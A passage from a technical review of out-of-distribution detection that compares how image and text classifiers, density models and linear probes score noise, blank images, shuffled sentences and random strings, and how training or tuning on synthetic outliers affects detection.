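| ConvNextV2, pretrained | 5 | 0 |
| ConvNext, ImageNet only | 16 | 15 |
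| DeiT3, ImageNet only | 14 | 15 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 0 | 1 |

After normalization, the number of failures across all 39 networks fell from 354 to 129 out of 663, and the number of networks that passed every test rose from 4 to 19. These 19 included 17 of the 21 networks pretrained on larger collections, but only 2 of the 18 trained on ImageNet alone. Normalization is therefore a much less reliable repair than the results for the first three networks suggest.

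Normalization also made the single Σ fit the classes better. For SwinV2, the mismatch fell from 0.26 to 0.12. The 5% of familiar photographs that the detector rejected came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalization and 728 afterwards, so the false alarms were less concentrated. For the well-behaved ViT, normalization didn't improve the fit, which was already good.

The remaining failures can't be due to length. On a ConvNext trained only on ImageNet, cosine similarity, which also ignores length, failed one unit test in the 2023 study. Normalized Mahalanobis distance failed 15 on the same kind of network. The two scores differ mainly in that Mahalanobis distance weights features by Σ⁻¹. If black images differ from photographs mainly in features that vary widely among photographs, this weighting shrinks the difference, as it did for point A in the two-feature example. That would explain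 the extra failures, though neither study tested it directly.

### A density model of pixels

Mahalanobis distance is a density model, up to a constant and a scaling factor, so it estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution. The density is highest at the class average, but in the example with 1,000 features, almost no class members lie near that point. A detector that also flagged inputs unusually close to the average would catch the vector of zeros, whose squared distance of 250 is far below the usual 1,000.

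Density models that work directly on pixels, without a classifier's features, have similar problems. PixelCNN++ predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplies the probabilities to get one for the whole image. Hendrycks and colleagues (2018) used a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 as a detector. Its AUROC was 100% on Gaussian noise, 44.2% on two-valued noise and 15.8% on house numbers. When a house number was paired with a CIFAR-10 photograph, the model gave the house number the higher probability about 84% of the time.

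Information theory explains part of this pattern. A probability p corresponds to a code length of −log2(p) bits, and no model's average code length for a source can be lower than the source's entropy. Uniform noise with 256 shades carries 8 bits per colour value, so every model must give it a very low probability on average. Two-valued noise carries only 1 bit per value, so a model can give it a higher probability than a detailed photograph. Photos of house numbers often have smooth backgrounds and little detail, so most of their pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours.

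A high probability can therefore mean that an image is simple rather than familiar. Testing this model only on Gaussian noise would have made it look like a perfect detector.

### Reading confidence and distance together

In the full results of Bitterwolf and colleagues, confidence and distance fail in opposite ways on some classifiers. The table shows the number of failed tests out of 17. BiT-M is a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The EfficientNet is a convolutional network also trained on a large collection of other photographs.

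| Classifier | MSP | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-M | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| DeiT3, ImageNet only | 4 | 16 | 15 | 7 |

When confidence is high but the distance is large, the feature vector is unusual but the softmax output doesn't show it. This seems to happen with BiT-M, where MSP accepted about half of the Gaussian noise and Mahalanobis distance accepted none. The network's features separate noise from photographs, so changing the score is enough to fix the detector.

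When confidence is low but the distance is small, the problem is more likely to be the distance measure than the features. The logits are computed from the features, so the features must contain some sign that the input is unusual. Nearest-neighbour distance and cosine similarity confirm this for the EfficientNet, since both passed every test. An evaluator who looked only at Mahalanobis distance might wrongly conclude that the network can't distinguish noise from photographs.

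The DeiT3 network's results are harder to interpret. It accepted every black, white and grey image when scored by cosine similarity, but none when scored by MSP or by a variant that applies a softmax to the cosine similarities. The variant's score is high only if an input is clearly more similar to one class than to the others, so the blank images were apparently similar to many class averages at once. CLIP classifiers that compare images with the names of the classes show the same pattern. On two of them, plain cosine similarity failed 15 and 14 tests, while the softmax variant failed 1 and 0.

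An input's distances to all the class averages are useful, not just the smallest one. *MahaVar* (2026) uses the variance of these distances. A familiar image should be close to one average and far from the rest, while a blank image may be about equally far from all of them. The method builds on normalized Mahalanobis distance and achieves a higher AUROC on ImageNet.

A synthetic input can get high confidence and a small distance even when the network hasn't mapped it to the same features as a known class. With the ConvNext trained only on ImageNet, MSP accepted 60.5% of the horizontally striped images and Mahalanobis distance accepted 87.5%, so at least 48% passed both. Cosine similarity accepted only 27.5%, so at least a fifth of all the striped images passed both scores but had features that cosine similarity could tell apart from those of most photographs. Before concluding that the features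 are the problem, an evaluator should try other distances, compare the feature vectors directly and look at earlier layers.

If confidence is low and the distance is large, the input is probably unfamiliar, but the two scores aren't independent evidence. Both are computed from the same feature vector, so neither can reflect a distinction that was lost earlier in the network.

A detector can also require an input to pass on both MSP and Mahalanobis distance. For the pretrained ConvNext, this would have rejected every image in the seven tests shown, because in each test at least one of the two scores rejected all the images.

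Combining the two scores produces more false alarms. If each threshold rejects 5% of familiar photographs, the combination rejects between 5% and 10%. Setting each threshold to reject 2.5% keeps the total at or below 5%, but each score then rejects fewer inputs overall, so the unit tests have to be run again at the new thresholds.

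## What do text classifiers do with random strings and scrambled text?

A classifier should not give a confident answer to a random string such as "qzv hwt xoplm", because the string contains no evidence for any class. A confident answer to a scrambled film review may well be right, since the review still contains words such as "wonderful" or "dull". Researchers have studied scrambled text much more closely than random strings.

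### Shuffled sentences

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers based on the pretrained language models BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They used six two-class tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. For each task, they kept only examples that the classifier had labelled correctly, took equal numbers from both classes, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. Accuracy was therefore 100% before shuffling, and random guessing would give 50%.

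| Task | Accuracy after shuffling | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence acceptable English? (CoLA) | 50.7% | 93% | 95% |
| Does one text follow from another? (RTE) | 75.7% | 81% | 80% |
| Do two questions ask the same thing? (QQP) | 83.2% | 96% | 94% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 83.9% | 97% | 94% |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 84.0% | 95% | 94% |
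| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 89.4% | 98% | 96% |

Shuffling the words left 75% to 90% of the correct predictions unchanged on five of the six tasks, and confidence fell by at most three points. More of them stayed the same when the researchers shuffled blocks of three neighbouring words instead of single words, which keeps phrases such as "not very good" together.

The exception is CoLA, a task that depends on word order. The CoLA classifiers correctly labelled most shuffled sentences unacceptable. Their accuracy falls to about 50% only because the scoring uses the labels of the original sentences, half of which were acceptable. These networks can therefore detect scrambled text if their training requires it, but training on sentiment or paraphrases mostly does not.

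Pham and colleagues also looked for the cues the classifiers used instead. In film reviews, the sentiment of a single important word predicts the label of the whole sentence at least 60% of the time. On QNLI, at least half of the correct predictions relied on 15 attention heads, components that link words to one another. These heads matched similar words in the question and the passage, whatever their order.

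### Nine ways to destroy a sentence

*BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) defines nine transformations meant to leave a text with no correct label. Three change the word order by sorting the words alphabetically, reversing them or shuffling them. Three others rank the words by their influence on the classifier's output, then drop the less influential half, replace it with random tokens, or replace it with copies of an influential word. Two apply only to pairs of texts and overwrite one text with words from the other. The ninth uses a crude translation program trained on examples of one class, which produces ungrammatical text full of that class's typical phrases.

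The table shows how often a RoBERTa classifier gave the transformed text the same label as the original. In the inference task, the classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

| Transformation | Inference (MNLI) | Paraphrase (QQP) | Sentiment (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | 79.1% | 88.3% | 83.3% |
| Reverse | 76.9% | 86.8% | 82.5% |
| Shuffle | 79.4% | 88.4% | 84.8% |
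| Drop half the words | 69.4% | 80.4% | 82.5% |
| Replace half with random tokens | 63.0% | 69.9% | 78.1% |
| Replace half with an influential word | 49.7% | 77.1% | 81.3% |
| Translation program | 57.0% | 72.5% | 75.2% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Average confidence fell from 98.3% on the original texts to 94.6% on the transformed texts for inference, from 98.9% to 98.8% for paraphrases, and from 99.8% to 99.1% for sentiment. Crowd workers judged 8% of the original sentences incomprehensible, compared with between 80% and 100% of the transformed ones, depending on the transformation.

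Expecting classifiers to do no better than guessing is too strict for some of these rows. Dropping or replacing only the less influential words keeps the words that determined the prediction, so many predictions should stay the same.

The result was similar across eleven models with different designs and kinds of pretraining. Agreement on the inference task ranged from 67% to 76%, and the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did slightly worse than the smaller ones.

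### Is a confident answer a mistake?

Gupta and colleagues argue that a reliable classifier should assign meaningless text a random label with low confidence. This seems too demanding for shuffled film reviews, because the words alone are enough to classify most of them. They trained a sentiment classifier only on shuffled sentences, and it labelled 92.0% of normal sentences correctly, compared with 94.0% for a classifier trained on normal text.

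Wording also provides much of the evidence in some newer tasks. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a simple classifier that counted words and word pairs was 85.5% accurate at identifying which chatbot had written a text, compared with 95.1% for a fine-tuned network.

The argument is weaker for inference. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words, but only the first follows from a report that the dog did the chasing. Gupta and colleagues asked people to reconstruct 450 transformed inference examples and then label them. Participants labeled 35% correctly, close to guessing, compared with 77% of the untransformed examples. However, the 450 examples covered all nine transformations, including one that leaves a single word, so people might do better on shuffled sentences alone.

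We can also treat the original label as correct and check whether the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. Even by this standard, the classifiers tested by Pham and colleagues were overconfident on shuffled text. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 4 points for RTE and by 10 for film reviews. The true gap is probably larger, because Pham and colleagues left out examples that the classifiers got wrong before shuffling, and shuffling would rarely correct those errors.

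### Training a classifier to reject scrambled text

Gupta and colleagues' sentiment classifier was similarly confident on real and transformed text, so no confidence threshold separated the two well. The best threshold they found rejected 36% of the transformed texts but lowered accuracy on normal reviews from 94.0% to 90.4%, counting rejected reviews as errors. Three standard methods for making confidence match accuracy more closely had almost no effect on how often the inference classifier kept its original label.

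Adding an "invalid" class and training on transformed examples worked much better than the threshold. The sentiment classifier then caught 96.4% of the transformed texts and was 92.8% accurate on normal reviews. The inference classifier caught 97.1% of the transformed texts, compared with 58.0% using the threshold.

A classifier with a class for unsuitable input can learn to recognize that class by its vocabulary instead of its lack of coherence. In *ShufText* (2021), simple and pretrained classifiers both learned to separate generic sentences from task-related ones, probably because the keywords differed. A shuffled sentence has the same words as the original, so a classifier must use some information about word order to reject it.

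### A word-averaging classifier on a random string

A classifier that averages its word vectors, like Hendrycks and Gimpel's film-review classifier, is simple enough to work through by hand. With two classes, we can reduce each token's vector to one weight, positive if the token is typical of favourable reviews and negative if it is typical of unfavourable ones. The classifier averages the weights to get a number a, and the probability of "positive" is

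1 / (1 + exp(−a)).

| Input | Token weights | Average | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the film was wonderful" | 0, 0, 0, 12 | 3 | 95% |
| "wonderful the was film" | 12, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 95% |
| A random string of six fragments | 4, −2, 5, −1, 3, −3 | 1 | 73% |
| One fragment repeated six times | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 99.3% |

The scrambled review gets 95% because of "wonderful". The random string gets 73% only because of the fragments that the tokenizer happened to produce.

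Longer random strings usually get lower confidence. If the token weights are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, the average of n weights has a standard deviation of 3/√n. The top class then typically gets 64% for a string of 12 tokens and 57% for one of 48. If the weights instead average 1 over the whole vocabulary, the predictions for long random strings all approach 73% positive.

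If a classifier adds the weights instead of averaging them, its confidence on random strings tends to rise with length. The standard deviation of the total grows to 3√n, which is 10.4 for 12 tokens, and the top class typically gets 99.9% of the probability. Repeating one fragment gives high confidence with either method, because no other weights cancel out that fragment's weights.

Transformers combine information from different tokens before they classify, so this calculation doesn't predict their confidence. But it is a reason to test random strings of several lengths, as well as strings of repeated characters.

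### Garbled text in the real world

Some classifiers encounter random-looking text in real data. For *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) trained language-identification programs that did well on standard test sets. When they applied one to about 100 billion web documents, it assigned garbled text to particular languages. Much of the text it labeled Aymara looked like random letters because it came from pages with non-standard fonts. Most of the text labeled Varhadi came from badly encoded PDF files, and a long run of the letter E was labeled Pular. They explain that repeating a letter sequence can raise the probability of one language, as in the averaging example.

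Later language identifiers had the same problem. According to *OpenLID-v3* (2026), the previous version of OpenLID assigned every text, including computer code and text with a broken encoding, to one of 200 languages. The new version adds a class for text that isn't language.

Detectors of AI-written text can fail in a similar way. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) describes one that uses the predictions of language models to decide whether a person or a machine wrote a text. It confidently classified random tokens as human-written. Their average score was about 1.35, compared with about 1 for human writing, and lower scores indicate a machine. A language model would almost never produce such a string, so the detector correctly rules out a language model as the source, but its only other label is "human".

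### Which score suits which change?

A language model can also serve as an OOD detector. It assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the usual score is the geometric mean of those probabilities:

score = exp( (1/T) · Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens) )

T is the number of tokens, and the perplexity is 1 divided by the score. Averaging over the tokens prevents long texts from getting low scores merely because they are long.

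Arora, Huang and He (2021) compared this score with MSP in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, and trained a RoBERTa classifier, both on the familiar texts.

| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | Other news topics | 78.9% | 60.2% |
| Four kinds of Wikipedia subject | Other kinds | 88.8% | 75.4% |
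| Short film reviews | Reviews of businesses | 57.5% | 98.7% |
| Long film reviews | Reviews of businesses | 67.1% | 77.9% |

MSP did better when the topic was new, and likelihood usually did better when the style or subject changed but the classes stayed the same. MSP depends on the features that separate the classes, such as "best" or "awful", which are much the same in film and restaurant reviews. Likelihood depends on every word, so "waiter" makes a text less probable under a model of film reviews. But a headline on a new topic may be nearly as predictable as one on a known topic.

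The classifier trained on short film reviews labelled 94.4% of business reviews correctly, slightly more than the 93.8% it got right on short film reviews, so MSP's poor result on business reviews isn't necessarily a failure.

Likelihood should detect random tokens easily. If tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, no model can have a typical perplexity below 50,000 on long strings, for the same reason that no model can compress pixel noise. The limit is lower for random letters. Twenty-two of them carry about 103 bits, so if the tokenizer splits them into 12 tokens, the minimum typical perplexity is about 390. That is still far above a good language model's perplexity on ordinary prose, which is usually in the tens or lower.

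Repetition has the opposite effect. On an existing test set in which each example has "and true is true" added five times, the AUROC of likelihood fell to 19.6%, so likelihood usually scored the repetitive texts as more familiar than normal ones. Arora and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this.

Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) found in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* that scrambled text is harder to detect as out-of-distribution than random tokens. They trained RoBERTa on headlines from seven news categories. To make synthetic headlines, they shuffled the words of all the headlines in a category and split them into new headlines of the original lengths.

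| Test texts | MSP | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed words from the known categories | 59.0% | 67.6% |
| Real headlines from other categories | 74.2% | 80.1% |
| Mixed words from other categories | 80.5% | 88.7% |
| Text in other languages | 95.1% | 99.6% |

Nearest-neighbour distance was the best of eight detectors on the mixed words from known categories, but it ranked a real headline above a synthetic one only about two times in three. The detectors therefore seem to respond much more to vocabulary than to grammar. A ten-word mixture of political terms still has a recognisable topic, so a classifier's high confidence in "politics" is again reasonable.

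### Distances between texts

Distance scores depend on whether the features come from the network before or after fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares both kinds of features on texts with a changed style or source and on texts from new classes.

| Score | AUROC, changed style | AUROC, new classes |
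|---|---|---|
| MSP | 65.5% | 77.8% |
| Likelihood | 74.3% | 61.0% |
| Mahalanobis, before fine-tuning | 93.3% | 74.2% |
| Mahalanobis, after fine-tuning | 72.3% | 88.5% |

Fine-tuning groups the features by class, which makes new classes easier to detect but removes other information. As the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on film reviews, its features became less useful for telling how long a sentence was or whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. They did not test fully scrambled text, but the loss of word-order information suggests that distance-based detection would work better on it before fine-tuning.

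Earlier layers may also help with detection. In *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, Chiang and Lee (2022) found that texts from other datasets stood out from the first layer onwards, though some became harder to distinguish in deeper layers. Texts in which an attacker had replaced words with synonyms stood out only in the last few layers.

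A model's features can clearly separate random letters from real words. *Signal in Noise* (2022) trained a linear classifier to tell common English words from random letter strings, using features from CharacterBERT, a version of BERT that reads individual characters. The classifier was right 98.9% of the time on new examples. But it had learned from examples of both kinds, while an ordinary distance detector learns only from familiar inputs.

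In *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026), a linear classifier trained with labels on features from a small language model separated hateful from ordinary tweets with an AUROC of 64.4%. A distance score that used the same features but was fitted only to the ordinary tweets reached 44.4%. This is below the 50% expected by chance, so the score tended to rank hateful tweets as more familiar than ordinary ones.

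The explanation is that the average squared distance of a group from the familiar centre has two parts:

average squared distance = (distance of the group's own centre)² + spread around that centre

Suppose familiar texts are centred on the reference point with a total variance of 10, so their average squared distance from it is 10. If unfamiliar texts are centred 2 away from that point but have a total variance of only 3, their average squared distance is 2² + 3 = 7, so they look more familiar than the familiar texts. Long random strings could produce this effect in a word-averaging network because their averages all lie close together.

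Text length can also make a detector look better than it is. One score in Saghir's study separated spam from normal messages with an AUROC of 91.9%, but only 53.0% when the two groups had similar lengths. Tests with random strings also need to use strings similar in length to the normal text.

### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web?

A random string is clearly unlike the training data of a classifier trained from scratch on film reviews. But most current text classifiers start from a network pretrained on a large share of the web, which contains access keys, hashes (codes that programs compute from files), broken encodings and garbled code. The network has probably processed many hashes, which look like random strings.

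Checking whether the exact string appeared in the training data doesn't separate random strings from ordinary text. A random string of 20 characters almost certainly didn't appear there, but most long sentences that people write are also new, and language models usually handle them without difficulty.

Often nobody outside the company that trained a model can check its training data. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a set of invented names, filtered against lists of real places and words. It calls the names "intentionally unfamiliar" because the filtering can't guarantee that they were absent from the training data.

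Saghir avoids the problem by defining OOD relative to the inputs a system normally receives in use, regardless of what the model saw in pretraining. By this definition, a hash is OOD for a film-review classifier but not for a program that searches code for leaked keys, even if both use the same language model. A test with random strings therefore has to specify the intended use as well as the model.

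### Probes on meaningless text

A probe is a small, usually linear classifier that uses a large language model's internal activations to estimate, for example, whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. Few published studies, even from 2025 and 2026, test how probes or other classifiers based on large language models respond to random or meaningless text. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes out-of-distribution detection designed for natural language as still underexplored.

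A linear probe computes w·h + b from the activations h, so its score depends only on the component of h along w. An input can have extremely unusual activations in every direction orthogonal to w and still get the same score as an ordinary input.

The closest evidence comes from grammatical sentences with invented names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models on statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A program generated the names from letter patterns in real names. Since neither place exists, the statement is neither true nor false relative to what the model has learned.

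Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently labelled these sentences true or false, even though they had a method for abstaining when the evidence was unclear. Some probes also gave confident labels to "the", "city" and "of", before the sentence had made any claim. When asked directly, the models tended to overuse one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B, for example, chose "false" too often.

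Probes with a third class, "neither", did substantially better. The best one used every token instead of only the last, and also worked better on subjects outside its training data. But its training examples for "neither" all contained invented names, so it may partly have learned to recognise made-up words. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a useful comparison with statements about fictional things, which also lack a real-world truth value but whose names probably occur in the language model's training data.

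Probes can also be tested for how much they depend on individual words, as BERT was with shuffled text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared probes for harmful requests with classifiers that used only the text. On prompts where alarming words appeared in both the harmful and the harmless requests, the probes reached AUROCs of 88% to 93%, compared with 73% for the best text-only classifier. On a second set of prompts, by other authors, the probes reached 67% to 84% and the text-only classifier 64%. The probes used more than the words, but much of their advantage disappeared on new data. Running them on shuffled versions of the same prompts would directly measure how much they depend on word order.

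## What happens when a detector is trained or tuned on synthetic inputs?

Ordinary training doesn't specify what a classifier should output for noise. Developers can add noise to the training data and penalise confidence on it, or they can leave the network unchanged and use noise to choose a detector's settings. Both methods use noise but no natural unfamiliar inputs during development, so a later test on natural unfamiliar inputs is still fair, though a later test on noise may not be.

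### A penalty for confidence

Hein and colleagues trained classifiers on a mixture of ordinary images and noise, minimising the sum

average of −log p_y(x) over training images + λ · average penalty over outliers

Here p_y(x) is the probability the network gives to the correct class of image x, so the first part is the usual training loss. The outliers are the noise images, and λ sets how much they count. The penalty for an outlier is the logarithm of its top class's probability. With ten classes, a noise image classified with 91% confidence has a penalty of ln 0.91 = −0.09. The lowest possible penalty is ln 0.1 = −2.30, reached when every class gets 10%. Hein and colleagues set λ to 1, which made half of every training batch noise.

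Hendrycks and colleagues' method, Outlier Exposure, minimises a similar sum, but its outliers are mostly real photographs or sentences. Its penalty averages −log p_k over all K classes and is also lowest when the classes are equally likely. For ten classes, the penalty is 2.30 when they are equally likely and 4.15 when one class gets 91% and the other nine get 1% each.

### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues used the same recipe for smoothed noise in training and in testing. These are their AUROCs for CIFAR-10 classifiers, with MSP as the score:

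| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed noise | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise altered by a search | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| House numbers | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet classes unlike those of CIFAR-10 | 85.8% | 85.3% | 85.9% |
| Classrooms | 87.2% | 86.4% | 85.8% |

Training on noise lowered the average confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. The error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 8.87%. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar photographs, the detector accepted 15% of house-number images, down from 78%, but it still accepted 72% of CIFAR-100 images, the same as before.

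The other classifiers show a similar pattern. A CIFAR-100 classifier improved from 71.0% to 87.4% on house numbers but slipped from 71.8% to 71.1% on CIFAR-10 photographs. A digit classifier improved only from 88.3% to 89.5% on handwritten letters. Hein and colleagues note that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images are similar in structure to the training images. Detection may have improved on house numbers because those images, like blurred noise, often have smooth areas and little detail, but the experiment doesn't test this.

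After training on noise, the CIFAR-10 network still averaged 98.5% confidence on images found by a search that started from noise (second row of the table). The digit classifier was an exception, with an AUROC of 99.8% on such images after training on ordinary noise alone.

To close the gap, Hein and colleagues ran a similar search during training. For each noise image, the program took 40 small steps towards higher confidence, changing no pixel value by more than 0.3, and then penalised the network for its confidence on the result. After this worst-case training, average confidence on the altered noise fell to 11.2% in a final test that used 200 steps. But the network's ability to recognise unfamiliar objects in natural photographs hardly changed.

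The improvement didn't extend to every meaningless image either. In the experiment with scaled and clipped noise, the house-number classifier trained on worst-case noise was still more than 95% confident on half of the images. At the classifier's median scaling factor of about 50, clipping turns about 94% of the pixels pure white, so these images look little like the smoothed noise used in training.

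### How much of the space does noise cover?

Training against noise can work very well in theory. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues explain in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) that a classifier trained to separate normal data from uniform noise will, with unlimited samples, find the region where normal data are concentrated. But the noise has to fill the rest of the space. Two features, each divided into ten intervals, give 100 cells. A CIFAR-sized image has 3,072 colour values, which divided the same way give 10^3072 cells, far too many for any training set to fill.

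Uniform noise also samples a narrow part of that space. The average brightness of a CIFAR-sized noise image has a standard deviation of only about 0.005 on a 0-to-1 scale, so nearly every image has an average between 0.48 and 0.52. A network could train on millions of these images without a single dark one among them. Smoothing and stretching the noise adds variety, but the images still contain no objects.

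Outliers don't need to fill the input space if they are well chosen. Liznerski and colleagues trained networks to treat one class of ImageNet photographs as normal and all others as anomalous. With only 256 random photographs as outliers, an ordinary classifier did better than the best earlier methods. Training with a single well-chosen outlier gave an AUROC of 79.3%.

Training on natural photographs as outliers did little to help detectors find subtle faults in manufactured objects, such as damaged screws. Several of the most successful methods for that task train on artificial defects instead. An outlier's usefulness therefore depends less on whether it is real or synthetic than on whether it differs from normal data in the same way as the anomalies the detector will encounter.

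### Training on real outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues first tried adding noise to training images to make outliers. They report, without giving figures, that the classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting new kinds of unfamiliar image. Hein and colleagues' house-number result shows that noise can sometimes help with natural images, but they blurred their noise and used it on its own, which may have made it harder to recognise by its fine grain alone.

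Varied photographs worked much better as outliers. For the CIFAR classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues used a collection of 80 million small web images, excluding those that also appeared in CIFAR. For larger images, they used ImageNet photographs from about 22,000 classes, excluding the thousand standard classes. They then trained existing classifiers for a few more rounds with the penalty. The table shows the AUROC of MSP before and after this additional training.

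| Classifier | Unfamiliar images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 94.7% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two-valued noise | 79.9% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Gaussian noise | 33.7% | 76.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Two-valued noise | 62.0% | 65.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Blobs | 48.2% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Textures | 70.4% | 98.5% |

The CIFAR-10 classifier improved on noise although its training outliers included none. It also improved on CIFAR-100, where training on noise had not helped. But the Tiny ImageNet classifier hardly improved on two-valued noise, so training on real photographs doesn't guarantee good results on synthetic images. Replacing MSP with a score that, like the training penalty, uses the probabilities of all the classes raised the AUROC on Gaussian noise from 76.5% to 97.1%, so the score was part of the remaining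 problem.

The variety of outliers mattered more than their number. With photographs from ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, a CIFAR-10 classifier's area under the precision-recall curve averaged 78.5%. The average rose to 85.1% with thirty classes and 85.3% with fifty. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million web images made almost no difference.

In a separate experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight. Detection improved on the hardest anomalies but became slightly worse on noise, so training a network to detect small differences in content doesn't necessarily teach it to reject images with no content.

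For text, they used Wikipedia sentences as outliers, and the average AUROC on film reviews rose from 61.6% to 89.3%. They found that the outliers had to resemble the familiar text in form. Otherwise, the network could separate the two by superficial cues and learn little else. Random strings would worsen this problem, since a network can reject them by their rare tokens alone.

Outlier Exposure doesn't protect a detector from deliberate changes to its inputs. The changes of one grey level that Chen and colleagues tested also defeated a CIFAR-10 detector trained this way. As with noise, a detector trained on ordinary outliers still fails on the worst cases close to them.

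### Outliers near the boundary

Early results with outliers from generative models were disappointing, although such models might supply realistic, varied outliers more conveniently than a photo collection. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method that trains a generator alongside the classifier, and the CIFAR-10 AUROC rose only from 88.1% to 89.6%. Further training of the same network on real photographs raised it to 97.2%.

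Much better generators have since become available, and recent methods use them to make outliers that closely resemble familiar images. A well-developed example is SynOOD, which Li, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). It starts with an ImageNet photograph, such as one of a panda, and proceeds as follows:

1. A language model that accepts images lists the other things in the picture, such as bamboo or a railing.
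2. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, repaints the picture with that list as its prompt.
3. An ordinary ImageNet classifier scores how familiar the new picture is, and the program adjusts the diffusion model's starting noise to move the picture towards the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar.
4. After three rounds of repainting, the picture keeps its setting but the main object has changed. In one example, lipsticks became flowers.

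The researchers then used about 50,000 such pictures to adjust a CLIP network. Their detector compares an image with the names of the ImageNet classes and with thousands of "negative labels", which are words for things outside those classes. Training moves the synthetic pictures and the negative labels closer together.

| Detector based on CLIP | Average AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
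| NegLabel (negative labels, no synthetic pictures) | 94.2% | 25.4% |
| Negative labels with simple generated pictures | 95.0% | 21.9% |
| AdaNeg | 96.7% | 18.9% |
| SynOOD | 97.0% | 14.3% |

The averages cover four sets of natural images. The simple pictures came from a diffusion model prompted with only the negative labels, so most of SynOOD's gain over NegLabel depends on guiding the pictures towards the boundary. AdaNeg, another recent detector that builds on negative labels, comes close to SynOOD in AUROC.

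SynOOD's gains over NegLabel are uneven. On two collections of scenes, Places and SUN, it raised the AUROC from 91.6% to 97.4% and from 95.5% to 95.8%, respectively. On a benchmark of near OOD images, where boundary pictures should help most, the AUROC rose from 75.5% to 77.6%, while some detectors trained on all of ImageNet reach about 80% to 82%. An outlier that one classifier places near the boundary may therefore not be a good stand-in for the unfamiliar objects that people find hard to tell apart.

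Other methods begin in feature space. In *BOOD* (2025), Liao, Yang and colleagues select the familiar feature vectors closest to a boundary between classes, push them across it, and use a diffusion model to turn the results into images. They report that this lowered the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by 29.6 percentage points compared with the best earlier method. An older method, VOS, trains on artificial feature vectors without making images. In the ImageNet comparison by Li and colleagues, it had an AUROC of 91.2%, compared with 91.5% for a simple score based on the logits.

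*GOOD* (2025) uses a classifier to guide a diffusion model towards sparsely populated regions of both image space and feature space. The paper notes that the diffusion model's own training may limit the diversity of the outliers. This matters because their variety made real photographs so useful. A generator trained on ordinary pictures may rarely produce sensor noise or a black frame, and training on difficult near outliers has already made noise detection slightly worse.

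For text, *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) uses a large language model to write outliers, then trains a detector on these and on familiar text, without any real unfamiliar text. The applications include toxic language detection, sentiment classification of reviews, and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. Because the outliers are fluent, the detector can't reject them for rare tokens or missing grammar, as it could with random strings. But they cover only the kinds of unfamiliar text specified in the prompts, and the detector may later receive other kinds.

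### Choosing settings on noise

Many detectors have settings to tune even when the network isn't retrained. ODIN has two, the temperature and the size ε of a small change made to the image in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence. This change usually raises confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between their scores.

Liang, Li and Srikant introduced ODIN in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). They tried 210 combinations of ten temperatures and 21 values of ε. For each unfamiliar dataset, they set aside 1,000 images, chose the combination that worked best on them, and tested it on the remaining images. A CIFAR-10 detector accepted 34.7% of cropped Tiny ImageNet photographs with MSP and 4.3% with ODIN. But a developer who doesn't know which images will arrive can't tune a detector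 this way. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that the procedure produces a different ε for every test set, and proposes choosing ε without any OOD data.

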